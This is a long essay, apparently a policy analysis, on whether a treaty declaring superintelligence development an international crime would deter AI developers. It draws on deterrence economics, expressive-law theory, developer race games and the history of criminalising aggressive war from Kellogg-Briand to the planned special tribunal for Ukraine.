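The International Law Commission tried for 25 years to make "crime" a workable legal label for the conduct of states. Article 19 of its 1976 draft defined an international crime as the breach of an obligation so essential to the international community that the community as a whole recognised the breach as a crime. Its examples included aggression, slavery, genocide and massive pollution of the atmosphere. In 1995, 19 years after adopting the article, the commission was still considering a report on what legal consequences such a crime should have.

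The label failed partly because nobody could say what made it criminal. In 1998 James Crawford, then in charge of the draft, argued that a real criminal law for states would need properly defined offences, a way to investigate them, fair trials and suitable sanctions. The draft provided almost none of this. A state cannot go to prison, and a heavy fine would fall on taxpayers who may have had no say in the crime. When the International Law Commission debated Crawford's proposal to delete the article, one member agreed that everything with "criminal connotations" could be deleted "without ill-effect".

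Politics mattered too. In *Definitely, Yes!* (1999), a defence of the concept of state crimes, Alain Pellet blamed a campaign by "a handful of powerful states", though he conceded that the word "crime" might be misleading. The final version, the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), refers instead to "serious breaches" of rules from which no state may exempt itself. When one occurs, other states must cooperate to end it, and must not recognise its results as lawful or help to maintain them. In *The New Draft Articles of the International Law Commission* (2001), Pellet was willing to give up the word "crime" as long as the substance remained.

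The commission therefore kept the duties and dropped the label, which is the reverse of a declaratory offence. If drafters of an ASI treaty could get only one, the duties seem more useful. MIRI's draft agreement already takes roughly this approach.

### What can follow without a sentence

Committing a crime can have consequences besides prison. A suspect may face extradition, her suppliers may become accomplices, and her bank may close her account. Most of the legal consequences, however, depend on another law.

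The clearest example is extradition, which treaties usually allow only if the act is a crime in both countries and punishable in both by at least a year in prison. An offence with no penalty does not meet the second condition. Negotiators could get round this by obliging each member state to criminalise the act and either extradite suspects or prosecute them, but that would require much more than a declaration.

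Universal jurisdiction lets a country prosecute certain crimes even if they took place abroad and neither the suspect nor the victim is its citizen. It can threaten suspects who travel. Ely Ould Dah, a Mauritanian army officer, came to France for military training, and French authorities arrested him for torturing prisoners in Mauritania. He fled, and in 2005 a French court sentenced him in his absence to ten years in prison. Mauritania had granted an amnesty, but the European Court of Human Rights found that France could still apply its own law. French judges could try him because a French statute gave them jurisdiction over torture committed abroad. A declaration would not have been enough to give them that power.

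Complicity could matter most for AI, because a laboratory depends on suppliers of chips, electricity and data centres. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. Dutch courts convicted him of aiding war crimes and sentenced him to more than 16 years. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any plan to destroy the Kurds. A cloud company that knew what its customer was building would have reason to worry about this precedent. But Dutch law already made the gas attacks a crime, and a supplier cannot be convicted of aiding AI development unless national law makes that development a crime too.

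The effect on contracts is less certain. Courts commonly refuse to enforce an agreement to commit a crime, and may also refuse on grounds of public policy, even where the law sets no penalty. In 2002 the House of Lords refused to recognise a decree that gave Kuwait Airways' aircraft to Iraq's airline, because the decree flagrantly breached international law. An English judge might take a similar view of a contract to supply chips for a project that was a crime under a widely accepted treaty. Or the judge might enforce the contract, reasoning that Parliament would have banned the project if it had wanted to.

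Insurers, lenders and recruits can respond to the offence by turning down business or a job, which requires no new law. Insurance policies often exclude deliberate crimes, and loan agreements often require the borrower to obey the law, but a label with no force in national law might not trigger either clause. A lender worried about its reputation could refuse anyway, though one that expected large profits from ASI might not.

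The label could also support a later prosecution. In 2009 the British Parliament extended its law on genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes back to acts committed since 1991. The law, which appears in the University of Nottingham's *Nullum crimen sine lege*, also limits the penalties for these older acts. For crimes against humanity and many war crimes committed before September 2001, the act must have been an offence under international law at the time. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together, concludes from the Strasbourg cases that countries can sometimes apply new criminal laws to old international crimes.

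The European Court of Human Rights does limit this. Lithuania defined genocide to include killing members of political groups, and the court would not let it apply that wider definition to killings in 1953. The court also rejected Bosnia's argument that the duty to punish war crimes overrode the ban on retroactive penalties. The United States would probably be stricter, because its constitution forbids Congress to punish acts that were not crimes at the time.

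### A one-sentence treaty against ASI

Suppose that 60 states, including Britain and France but not the United States or China, ratify a treaty whose only operative sentence is "Developing artificial superintelligence is an international crime." An American executive reads it and asks her lawyers what has changed.

The first question would be what ASI means, since the American and British bills already define it differently. European courts might not be very sympathetic to an executive who pleaded confusion. In judging whether a defendant could have foreseen her liability, the European Court of Human Rights considers her position, and it has expected senior politicians and military commanders to know more than ordinary people. It also allowed Germany to apply a fairly wide interpretation of genocide to Nikola Jorgic's crimes in Bosnia, because the interpretation was consistent with the essence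 of the offence. An executive with a large legal department could expect similar treatment. But the essence of genocide was much clearer than that of building ASI would be under this treaty.

The lawyers would then look for a penal law, which the treaty does not require any state to pass. Britain might enact something like ControlAI's bill, but France could do nothing and still comply with the treaty. This is a much weaker commitment than states made on genocide or chemical weapons. The executive would be safe from prosecution at home under *Hudson and Goodwin*, and the ICC could not try her for a crime that is not on its list.

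Her position would change if France passed a statute with a penalty and universal jurisdiction. French police could then arrest her at a Paris airport for work she had done in California. The United States would not extradite her for work that was legal there, so she could avoid arrest by staying at home. That might seriously inconvenience an executive whose company had a large Paris office, but it would probably not make her abandon the project.

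If France passed its law only years later, prosecutors might try to apply it to her earlier work, as Latvia did with Kononov. I expect they would fail, because training a model resembles no established crime, so a court would have no obvious penalty to borrow. Kononov's case involved killing villagers, which closely resembles murder, and every legal system already punishes murder. Her lawyers might still advise her to take the risk seriously, since a government that is reluctant to legislate now could easily change its mind during her career.

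The drafters could fix much of this with two more sentences, one requiring each state to punish ASI development with a substantial prison term and another requiring it to extradite or prosecute suspects. They would also need a definition. These changes would not persuade the United States or China to join, and governments may prefer the one-sentence version because it requires so little of them.

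Lawyers can work all this out from legal texts, but they cannot learn from those texts whether the executive would stop. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but countries had already gone 16 years without using one when the Assembly adopted resolution 1653. Lawyers cannot tell from its wording whether the label, the fear of retaliation or something else has restrained countries since.

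## Theories of why a criminal label would change behaviour

Some theorists think people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment. Others think a law can change behaviour even when nobody expects the state to enforce it. A bare declaration against superintelligence could work only if the second group is right.

### Crime as a gamble

The standard theory of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's 1968 economics article *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if she expects to gain more from it than from using her time and resources in other ways. On this view, criminals want much the same things as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose from crime.

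In a simplified version of the model, a person gains b from offending and faces a punishment of size s with probability p, where b and s are in the same units. She offends if b is greater than p × s. Suppose that b is 10 and s is 100. If p is 0.05, the expected punishment is 5, and she offends. If p is 0.2, the expected punishment is 20, and she obeys. The law deters her once p rises above 0.1.

Punishment requires detection, a charge and a conviction, so p is the product of the probabilities of each step. Suppose the executive sees a 50% chance that inspectors would detect her training run, a 50% chance that a prosecutor would then charge her, and an 80% chance that a jury would then convict. This makes p 0.2. If a new president cuts the chance of a charge to 20%, p falls to 0.08 and she goes ahead, even though the statutory sentence has not changed.

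The full version of Becker's model measures utility rather than money, so it allows for attitudes to risk. Compare a 10% chance of losing 100 with a 20% chance of losing 50. The average loss is 10 in both cases, but people who dislike risk fear the first more, and people who enjoy risk fear the second more. People with experience of the courts commonly held that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity. Becker showed that, in his model, this implies that offenders like risk. The founders of AI companies may like risk too, since starting a company is a gamble. If they do, more inspectors would deter them better than longer sentences.

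He also pointed out that the same prison term costs more in lost earnings to someone who could earn more outside. Twenty years would therefore be an unusually heavy penalty for a chief executive, even without counting her loss of freedom.

### Delay, optimism and the gain from being first

A complicated trial with appeals could take many years, and most people care less about a distant loss than an immediate one. If the executive discounts the future at 10% a year, a punishment of 100 that begins in ten years counts for about 39 today. With a p of 0.2, the expected punishment falls from 20 to less than 8, which no longer outweighs a gain of 10.

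She also acts on her own estimate of p, which may be wrong. If p is really 0.2 but she puts it at 0.05 because she is confident that her lawyers would get her off, she will break the law. She may later go to prison for it, but the threat of prison will not have deterred her.

The gain from being first could matter more than either. If the first company to build ASI expects to dominate the world economy, b might be 50 rather than 10, and p would have to exceed 0.5. A ban could increase the gain, because an executive who broke it while all her competitors obeyed would have no rivals in building ASI.

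A legislature might respond by raising s, because detection requires police, inspectors and courts, while a longer sentence costs almost nothing to write. Becker found that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely severely. He noted that English-speaking countries had leaned that way in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But severity has a limit. If the executive counts life in prison as a loss of 100 and b is 50, no sentence that Parliament or Congress could write would deter her when p is 0.2.

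A forfeiture rule like the one in ControlAI's draft would help, because the executive would keep the gain only if she escaped punishment. She would then have a (1 − p) chance of gaining 50 and a p chance of losing 100, so a p above one-third would be enough to stop her. Without forfeiture, p would have to be above one-half.

### When nobody is left to punish

Becker's model assumes that the state will still exist after the crime. That is reasonable for burglary or fraud, but not for the catastrophe that supporters of a ban on ASI fear, which would leave no working courts. Even a system that obeyed its owner might give her, or the government backing her, so much power that no one could prosecute her.

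Only detection before completion therefore counts towards p. If inspectors would eventually identify 90% of secret projects but only 5% before completion, p would be 0.05 for an executive who expected to succeed, even if every prosecution ended in a conviction. The law would fail to deter the executive, even though an official could truthfully report a detection rate of 90%.

The problem is worst with the people who most need deterring. An executive who is sure she can control the system expects both an enormous reward and immunity, so a penalty that arrives after completion won't deter her. If a project falls short of ASI, prosecutors can still take its developers to court, which is a good reason to criminalise attempts, as the American bill does.

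A criminal ban could also make things worse once a project was under way. Suppose the executive has nearly finished when she learns that inspectors are coming. If she stops, she faces prison for what she has already done, whereas finishing might put her beyond the law, so the threat of punishment gives her a reason to hurry. Drafters could reduce this danger by promising lighter treatment to developers who stop and report themselves, but too generous a promise would make it less risky for developers to start a forbidden project.

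Precursor offences allow an earlier arrest, but only if someone detects the work that early.

### What deterrence requires

Under this model, a criminal ban would deter the executive only if all these conditions held:

1. **A knowable line.** She can tell in advance which projects are crimes. If she might go to prison for either of two projects, choosing the lawful one does little to protect her.
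2. **Early detection.** Inspectors or informants can find the project before it produces a system that the authorities cannot control.
3. **Attribution to a person.** Investigators can prove who ordered or carried out the work. Otherwise the punishment falls on the company's shareholders, and she keeps her own share of the gain.
4. **A willing prosecutor.** The government would bring the case even against a company that it regarded as a national asset.
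5. **No safe haven.** She cannot avoid punishment by moving the work to a country that would neither prosecute nor extradite her.
6. **A penalty that outweighs the gain.** After she allows for delay and her chance of escape, the expected punishment is worse than giving up the project, including the benefit of being first.

A long sentence cannot make up for the complete absence of any of the first five. If no prosecutor would ever bring a case, for example, p is zero, so the expected punishment is zero even if the maximum sentence is life.

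### Obedience without fear

Most people obey many laws they could safely break. In *Law, Coercion, and Expression* (2015), the economist Eric Rasmusen wrote that nobody believes penalties explain all compliance, and doubted that they were even the typical motive. If he is right, a criminal label could be useful even without a penalty.

In *On the Expressive Function of Law*, Cass Sunstein (1996) distinguished laws that control behaviour directly from laws that work by "making statements", and he was interested in how such statements might change social norms. He observed that nearly everything people do carries a meaning. A lawyer who wears a loud tie to court, he suggested, reveals something about how he sees himself and others. Building the most powerful AI system in the world currently suggests ambition and technical brilliance. If the law called it a crime, the same job might suggest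 recklessness, and an engineer might be embarrassed to tell people about it.

A change of this kind could happen quickly. In *Social Norms and Social Roles*, also from 1996, Sunstein argued that norms are often fragile because people follow them without much allegiance. "Norm entrepreneurs" can exploit this and set off a cascade. Suppose one engineer would quit as soon as the law passed, a second would quit if one colleague had, a third if two had, and so on. The law directly causes only one resignation, but the whole team leaves. If the second engineer needed to see two colleagues quit first, the cascade would stop after one resignation.

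### Cooter on tipping points

Robert Cooter (1998), in *Expressive Law and Economics*, explained more exactly when an unenforced law could have a large effect. He imagined a community in which each person can do right or wrong, and the payoff from each choice depends on how many others make it. If only one mixture of the two is stable, enacting a law without enforcing it brings modest benefits at best, and only if people respect the law enough to put pressure on wrongdoers.

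Other communities have a tipping point. In one of Cooter's examples, everyone starts out doing wrong, but if at least 31% switch, doing right becomes more rewarding and others follow until 75% are doing right. If only 25% switch, they gradually go back to doing wrong. In another example, at least 76% must switch, but if they do, everyone else joins them.

He suggested that bans on smoking in American airports and laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their pets work like this. Most people complied once they knew about the rule, and rude remarks from strangers got many of the others to comply.

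Superintelligence is a much harder case. If a quarter of dog owners ignored the rule, the pavements would still be far cleaner than before, but if four companies could build ASI and one ignored the ban, the ban could fail completely. Cooter thought it would take state coercion to reduce wrongdoing below the level where such a community settles.

A law can also change what people want. Cooter called a norm internalised when someone will make a sacrifice to uphold it, as an engineer does if she gives up a large bonus rather than work on a forbidden system. He argued that people have a reason to acquire such a commitment when it brings them better opportunities. In his main example, contract law makes honesty profitable, and so encourages people to become honest. But contract law does this through penalties, so the example gives little reason to think that a criminal label without penalties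 would change what people want.

Cooter was cautious about this approach because lawmakers seldom know where the tipping point is. He also warned that laws breed disrespect when they impose irrelevant or immoral duties, or demand more than people can accomplish. Engineers might lose respect for a ban on ASI if they thought it also covered their ordinary research tools.

### McAdams on expectations and information

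In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), the legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that a law can work even if nobody respects it. He gives the example of a government that tells drivers to keep left but never punishes anyone for driving on the right. If there were no existing custom, most drivers would probably keep left, because each would expect the others to do so and nobody wants a head-on collision. The announcement creates a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for people to coordinate on it.

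Anyone can create a focal point, but McAdams thought that governments have some advantages. New laws usually get publicity, and an official rule stands out from the many private opinions. An executive may have seen a hundred similar open letters against superintelligence and as many in favour of it. She would notice a statute more easily, and she would know that her competitors had noticed it too.

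Existing habits limit this power. If everyone already drives on the right, an unenforced instruction to drive on the left would probably change nothing. AI companies are already in the habit of racing each other, so the law would have to break that convention as well as introduce a new one.

Focal points can also matter when people's interests partly conflict. In McAdams's example, a smoker and a non-smoker both want their own way but would hate a public row. A no-smoking rule makes both expect the non-smoker to insist, so the smoker gives in. An engineer who objected to a forbidden project might be in a similar position to the non-smoker when dealing with her manager. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) found some support for this idea in a laboratory game. A later study, *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, describes the theory as exceedingly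 difficult to test in the field.

McAdams also argued that laws convey information. When a legislature bans something, people may learn that the public disapproves of it or that it is more dangerous than they thought. He and Dhammika Dharmapala based the argument about danger on Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If 101 legislators judge a question independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

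A legislature's vote to criminalise dangerous AI development might not impress an AI executive. Legislators often vote with their party, so their judgements are far from independent, and she probably thinks she understands the technology better than they do. She would learn more from the vote about public disapproval, particularly if she had assumed that most voters didn't care.

### Two games between rival developers

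Whether a focal point could stop a race depends on what the developers want. Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, the one who holds back gets 0. The payoff to the one who races alone determines which of two games they are playing.

| Her payoff | Rival holds | Rival races |
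|---|---|---|
| She holds | 4 | 0 |
| She races, Assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| She races, Prisoners' Dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the Assurance game, racing alone has a payoff of 3, so each developer would rather hold if the other does. McAdams (2008), in *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma*, compared games of this type to a bank run. Depositors prefer to leave their money in the bank if they expect others to do the same, but prefer to withdraw it if they expect others to withdraw. Similarly, two developers who would both prefer to stop can keep racing because neither trusts the other to stop.

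Let q be the probability a developer assigns to her rival holding. Holding gives her 4q on average, and racing gives her 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2, so holding is at least as good once q reaches two-thirds. If a criminal label raised each developer's confidence that the other would hold from 40% to 70%, both would switch from racing to holding, even if neither expected a court to enforce it.

If losing the race was a disaster, the label would have to make developers more confident that their rivals would hold. McAdams noted that a focal point may not reassure people when a failure to coordinate would be very harmful. Suppose a developer who holds alone gets −10 instead of 0, perhaps because her rival would ruin her company. She would then need to be at least 92% sure that the rival would hold. More competitors also make trust harder. If she has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance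 of holding, the chance that they all hold is only 59%. If a single defector was enough to make her restraint useless, she would race even in the milder version of the game, because 59% is below the two-thirds chance she needs there.

In the Prisoners' Dilemma, if a developer's rival holds back, she gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the rival races, she gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back. A label without sanctions doesn't help here, because even a developer who completely trusts her rival to hold back gets more by racing.

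Sanctions can change this. Suppose each developer expects punishment to reduce her payoff from racing by e, where e is p × s. Her expected payoff from racing is now 5q + 2(1 − q) − e, and holding is at least as good once q reaches 2 − e. If e is less than 1, she will race even if she is certain her rival will hold. If e is 1.5, she will hold if she thinks her rival is at least 50% likely to hold. If e is more than 2, she will hold whatever she expects her rival to do.

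A moderate penalty can therefore work if developers also trust each other, which they are more likely to do if they face the same penalty. An American executive who is certain that a Chinese laboratory will race has a q of zero, so American law would have to threaten her with an e of more than 2. A country that bans ASI on its own needs tougher enforcement than one that bans it together with its rivals.

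Developers may also have different incentives to race. One who fears losing control of the technology might gain little from racing alone, while one who expects to control it might gain a great deal. If the cautious developer knows this about her rival, she will race too. McAdams made a similar point about unusually fierce fighters, who gain from conflict when most people would rather avoid it, and concluded that society would need sanctions to stop them.

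A modeller can easily make these games support almost any conclusion. Eric Posner, in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, complained that such models of social norms seemed able to explain too much. He wrote that they are good at showing that rational people could cooperate but less good at showing that they must. Changing one payoff from 3 to 5 was enough to make the label useless, and nobody can directly observe what an AI executive thinks that payoff is.

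Still, legal texts without legal force have sometimes coordinated people. In 1948 the US Supreme Court made racial covenants, agreements that barred homeowners from selling to people who were not white, unenforceable. McAdams described research by Richard Brooks on Chicago, which found that the void covenants still coordinated white homeowners, estate agents and government agencies, helping to keep neighbourhoods segregated. The homeowners already wanted to exclude black buyers, and the covenants reassured them that their neighbours would do the same. A criminal label on ASI might likewise work only if developers already wanted to hold back.

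### Cheap credit and costly signals

A sceptic would reply that these theories are too quick to assume legislators intend to change behaviour. A politician who votes for a 20-year sentence gets credit from worried voters on the day of the vote, whether or not anyone ever enforces the law. Inspectors and prosecutors cost money, and catching a popular company could lead to job losses in her district, so she does best to support a harsh offence and leave enforcement to someone else. On this view, criminal labels are common because politicians benefit from voting for them and risk little, so how common they are is almost no evidence of whether they work.

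This objection is serious because AI executives can follow politics as well as anyone. If they think a ban is only symbolic, they will not expect their rivals to obey it, so it will also fail as a focal point. Symbolic crimes can also do harm if voters believe the problem is solved and stop asking for inspections. Sunstein would not defend such a law, since he argued that legal statements with bad consequences should not be enacted, however noble they seem.

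The sceptic's argument is less conclusive about what happens after a law is passed, because a prosecutor may enforce it even if legislators only wanted to please voters. Until that happens, other people need some way to tell whether a government is serious or only wants to look serious.

Costly signalling is one explanation. An action reveals commitment if it would bring a greater loss than someone who was pretending would accept. Suppose a government that really wants to stop ASI would accept a loss of up to 10 to convince others of this, while a government that only wants a reputation for caution would accept a loss of up to 2. If voting for a UN resolution brings a loss of 1, both will vote for it and observers can't tell which is committed. If prosecuting the country's leading AI company brings a loss of 5, only the committed government will do it.

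This could determine whether a foreign rival in the Assurance game stops racing. If the rival initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the government is committed, the resolution leaves its estimate at 40%, which is too low for it to stop. The prosecution would raise the estimate close to 100%. Prosecuting a foreign company would be much less convincing, since the government might only be protecting its own industry.

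Even a domestic prosecution can mislead observers. The prosecuted company might be weak, or its owner might be an enemy of the president. A government could also shut down a private laboratory and secretly continue the work in a military one. The prosecution would then show only that the government disliked private competition, so observers would probably want inspections as well.

### What an expressive effect requires

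A label can change what developers expect of each other without a court or a prison, but it has its own conditions:

- **Common knowledge.** Developers know about the law and know that their rivals know about it.
- **A message that stands out.** Other authorities do not loudly contradict it. An American ban would have to compete with a president who has promised to encourage superintelligence.
- **A line that rivals can see.** Each developer has a fair idea of whether the others are complying. For deterrence, it would be enough if inspectors knew.
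- **A shared preference for stopping.** Every developer able to build the system would rather hold if the others did. One that would gain more by racing alone can undo the effect.
- **Enough confidence.** Past conduct or costly signals persuade developers that their rivals will probably hold.

A label could work through a company's own staff without some of these, because engineers can refuse to build a system even if their employer wants to race. The engineers would have to respect the lawmakers or share their view of the danger, as Cooter's theory implies, and they would have to be hard to replace. If the company could hire other engineers or use AI systems to do the same work, the refusal might delay the company by only a few weeks.

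## The outlawing of aggressive war, 1924 to 2026

States began to call aggressive war a crime in the 1920s, but no court punished anyone for it until 1946. For about two decades, national leaders planning such a war knew that other governments had condemned it, but no text made it punishable by prison. An AI executive would be in much the same position under a declaration that set no penalties.

### A crime without a penalty, 1924 to 1939

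The victors of the First World War considered prosecuting the people who had started it. In 1919 their legal commission advised that starting a war was not a crime under existing law, and recommended making it punishable in future. The Treaty of Versailles nevertheless accused the German emperor, Wilhelm II, of a "supreme offence against international morality". He had fled to the Netherlands, which refused to hand him over.

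The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, took up the idea in a 1923 draft treaty that called aggressive war an international crime. About half of the 29 governments that considered it were in favour, and the others objected mainly that aggression was hard to define. The League's next attempt, the 1924 *Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, usually called the Geneva Protocol, repeated the label. It would have made an aggressor state pay the costs of the war, but it set no punishment for the people who ordered the war. The League's Assembly recommended it unanimously, but a new British government then rejected it, only Czechoslovakia ratified it, and it never came into force.

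In September 1927 the Assembly declared, again unanimously, that a war of aggression was an international crime. The German, Italian and Japanese delegates all voted for this purely declaratory offence.

The treaty that states did ratify left out the word "crime". In the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928), known as the Kellogg-Briand Pact after the American and French ministers who negotiated it, governments condemned war as a way to settle disputes, renounced it "as an instrument of national policy" and promised to settle their conflicts only by peaceful means. A Nuernberg Military Tribunal later counted 63 nations that had agreed to this. But Frank Kellogg, the American minister, assured the other governments that each state could decide for itself when it needed to fight in self-defence, and Britain reserved its freedom of action in "certain regions of the world", which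 it did not name.

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. All three had voted to label aggressive war a crime and had ratified the pact banning it. Lawfare quotes the foreign policy scholar James Lindsay, who called the pact "the international equivalent of an air kiss". We cannot count the wars that other leaders considered and dropped, but the label clearly did not stop the governments that most needed restraining.

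The outlawing of aggressive war did affect how Japan and Germany presented their wars. Japan called its fighting in China an "incident" and avoided declaring war, and SS men staged a fake Polish attack on a German radio station the night before Germany invaded Poland. Both governments cared enough about being accused of aggression to lie about it, but they still went to war. An AI company could respond to a declaration similarly, by describing a forbidden project as an ordinary coding assistant.

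### The answer at Nuremberg

In August 1945 the Allies signed a charter for a tribunal at Nuremberg. It defined "crimes against peace" as planning, preparing, starting or waging a war of aggression or a war that broke treaties, and it let the judges impose death or any other punishment they thought just. The defence lawyers objected that no penalty for aggressive war existed when their clients planned it, so punishing them would break the principle of legality.

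The judges replied that the charter bound them, so they did not strictly need to decide the point, but they gave two arguments on it anyway. First, they said that the legality principle was a principle of justice, and that the defendants must have known they were doing wrong when they attacked neighbours in breach of treaties. Letting them go unpunished would therefore be more unjust than punishing them.

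The second argument was an analogy with the laws of war. The Hague Convention of 1907 had banned practices such as the use of poisoned weapons, but it did not call them crimes, set a sentence or name a court. Military courts had still punished soldiers for such acts for many years. The judges reasoned that the lack of a stated penalty should not protect the leaders who had broken the Kellogg-Briand Pact, since it had not protected those soldiers.

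The argument about fairness is convincing up to a point. Germany's foreign minister could hardly claim he thought the invasion of Poland was lawful. But someone can know that an act is wrong, or even that it breaks a treaty, without knowing that he could be hanged for it.

There was less legal precedent for punishing aggressive war than for punishing war crimes. By 1939 there had been a long series of war crimes trials, but no court had ever convicted a leader of starting a war. In 1919 the Allies' own commission had advised against such charges and recommended creating penalties for future wars, but the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact included none. Lawyers disagreed about the charge even at the time of the Nuremberg trial. Sheldon Glueck, a Harvard professor, defended it in 1946 after taking the opposite view in an earlier book. At the Tokyo trial, the Indian judge Radhabinod Pal rejected it altogether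 and would have acquitted every defendant.

The tribunal's composition also weakened its authority. The Soviet Union supplied one of the judges, although it had joined Germany in dividing Poland and the League had expelled it for attacking Finland.

The Allies could hold these trials only because they had defeated and occupied Germany and Japan, and so had the suspects in custody. A German leader who expected to win in 1939 had no reason to worry about being tried. An executive who expects ASI to put her beyond the law's reach would likewise have no reason to worry.

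### Sentences for aggression alone

The Nuremberg judges convicted 12 men of crimes against peace. Eleven of them were also guilty of war crimes or crimes against humanity, so their sentences do not show how the judges would have punished aggression by itself. The judges convicted the twelfth, Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess, of crimes against peace and of conspiring to commit them, acquitted him of the other charges and sentenced him to life. He died in prison in 1987.

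The Tokyo tribunal convicted 25 men in 1948, 15 of them only of crimes against peace. Fourteen of those 15 received life sentences, and the former foreign minister Shigenori Togo received 20 years. The seven men sentenced to hang were all responsible for atrocities. So no defendant at either trial was hanged only for starting a war, perhaps because some judges were uneasy about imposing the death penalty for so new a crime. Bert Röling, the Dutch judge at Tokyo, expressed this unease in his dissent. The Allies and Japan soon became less interested in punishment, and the last of the Tokyo prisoners were paroled in 1956.

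American judges at Nuremberg then tried directors of the chemical company IG Farben and the arms maker Krupp for helping to prepare aggressive war. The judges acquitted all of them on that charge, but convicted many of plunder or of using forced labour. In the Farben case, they reasoned that the people who led the country into war were guilty of the crime, and not those who followed and supplied them. This is an awkward precedent for a ban on ASI, because the people who decide to build it would mostly run companies.

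### The long gap and the Kampala definition

In 1946 the UN General Assembly unanimously affirmed the principles of the Nuremberg judgment, and many people expected a permanent court to follow. Governments first had to agree on what aggression was. The Assembly adopted a definition only in 1974, half a century after the Geneva Protocol, and it served mainly to guide the Security Council and created no court. Between 1946 and 1974 the Soviet Union invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, but none of their leaders faced an international trial.

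National courts did little to fill the gap. In 2003 protesters broke into a British air base to obstruct the invasion of Iraq, and argued in court that they were trying to prevent a crime of aggression. In *R v Jones* (2006), the House of Lords accepted that aggression was a crime under international law, but rejected their defence because Parliament had never made it a crime in English law. Britain had supplied a judge and an alternate to the Nuremberg tribunal, yet almost 60 years later the label still had no force in English courts.

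The states that created the ICC in 1998 put aggression on its list of crimes but postponed the definition. They agreed on one in June 2010 in Kampala, Uganda. The crime consists of planning, preparing, initiating or executing an act of aggression that manifestly violates the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale. Only someone who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it. This leadership clause excludes ordinary soldiers and nearly all officials. It would also exclude most company executives, so a treaty on ASI that copied it would not cover the people its drafters most wanted to deter.

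To reach agreement, the negotiators limited the ICC's jurisdiction over aggression. The court can usually try citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory, but not for aggression. This protects American, Russian and Chinese leaders, whose governments can also veto a referral by the Security Council. When the members activated the court's power over aggression from 17 July 2018, they also agreed to exempt citizens of member states that had not ratified the amendment. Britain and France, neither of which had ratified it, were among the states that urged this exemption. The leaders of all five permanent members of the Security Council, the states with the greatest capacity to wage aggressive war, were therefore safe from prosecution for it at the ICC.

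### Russia's invasion and the special tribunal

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, less than four years after the ICC's new power took effect. President Putin claimed to be acting in self-defence and called the war a "special military operation". Because of the Kampala limits, he had no reason to expect the ICC to charge him with aggression, so his decision to invade is weak evidence of whether a credible threat of prosecution would have stopped him.

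Ukraine's own law makes aggressive war a crime. *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression* (Zubova, 2026) reports that Ukrainian courts have convicted several Russian and Ukrainian nationals of this crime and refined its definition and scope to comply with international law. In 2016 a Kyiv court sentenced two captured Russian servicemen to 14 years for offences that included waging aggressive war, and Ukraine exchanged them for a Ukrainian pilot within weeks. National prosecutors can bring such cases without an international court, but mostly against people who had no say in the decision to invade.

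In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, agreed to create a special tribunal to try the leaders. Its statute borrows the Kampala definition, including the leadership clause, and, like the ICC's, allows sentences of up to life in prison. To avoid the ICC's limits, the tribunal relies on Ukraine's jurisdiction over crimes on its own territory. The judges can try suspects in their absence, but anyone convicted this way has the right to a new trial.

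The judges cannot confirm an indictment against a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister. They must suspend the case until that person leaves office or a competent authority waives their immunity. The Insider's *A tribunal in waiting* pointed out that this protects Putin for now. Generals and security chiefs have no such protection. The rule probably reflects existing international law on immunity, but it gives a president who fears prosecution another reason to stay in power.

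The tribunal had not opened by early December 2026. At least 16 participants must complete their domestic procedures before its management committee can start work. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Parliament backs Ukraine's joining management committee of special tribunal on Russian aggression*, Ukraine became the tenth to do so on 25 November, 39 participants intend to join, and the tribunal should begin operating in 2027. UNN's *Zelenskyy signed the law on Ukraine's participation* reported that President Zelenskyy has since signed the accession law. The list of intended members in the Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for Ukraine* includes Britain, France and Germany but not the United States.

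Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told the Kyiv Independent that the strength of international justice "lies in its inevitability". Deterrence would require punishment to be that certain, but it has been less certain for Russian leaders. The trials may still happen long after the invasion. *What Made the Extraordinary African Chambers Work?* (Arinze-Onyia, 2026) draws a comparison with the special court in Senegal that convicted Chad's former dictator Hissène Habré in 2016, more than 25 years after he lost power. Habré was living in Senegal, so the court could arrest him, whereas the officials Ukraine wants to try can stay in Russia.

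### Hathaway and Shapiro on conquest

Prosecutions have been too rare to explain much, but outlawing war may have worked in another way. In their 2017 book *The Internationalists*, the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that the Kellogg-Briand Pact helped end a world in which strong states could lawfully take land from weak ones.

Their main evidence is that conquests became rarer. Using data from the Correlates of War project, which records conflicts and territorial changes since 1816, they found an average of one conquest every ten months between 1816 and 1928, according to ISSF's *Roundtable XXI 15*, a scholarly discussion of the book. Bunk gives their figure for the past seven decades as one every four years. History News Network reports their estimate that a typical state had a 1.33% chance of being conquered in any given year before the pact (about once in 75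 years) and a 0.17% chance afterwards (about once in 590 years). In the earlier period, conquerors took almost 115,000 square miles a year, roughly the area of Italy.

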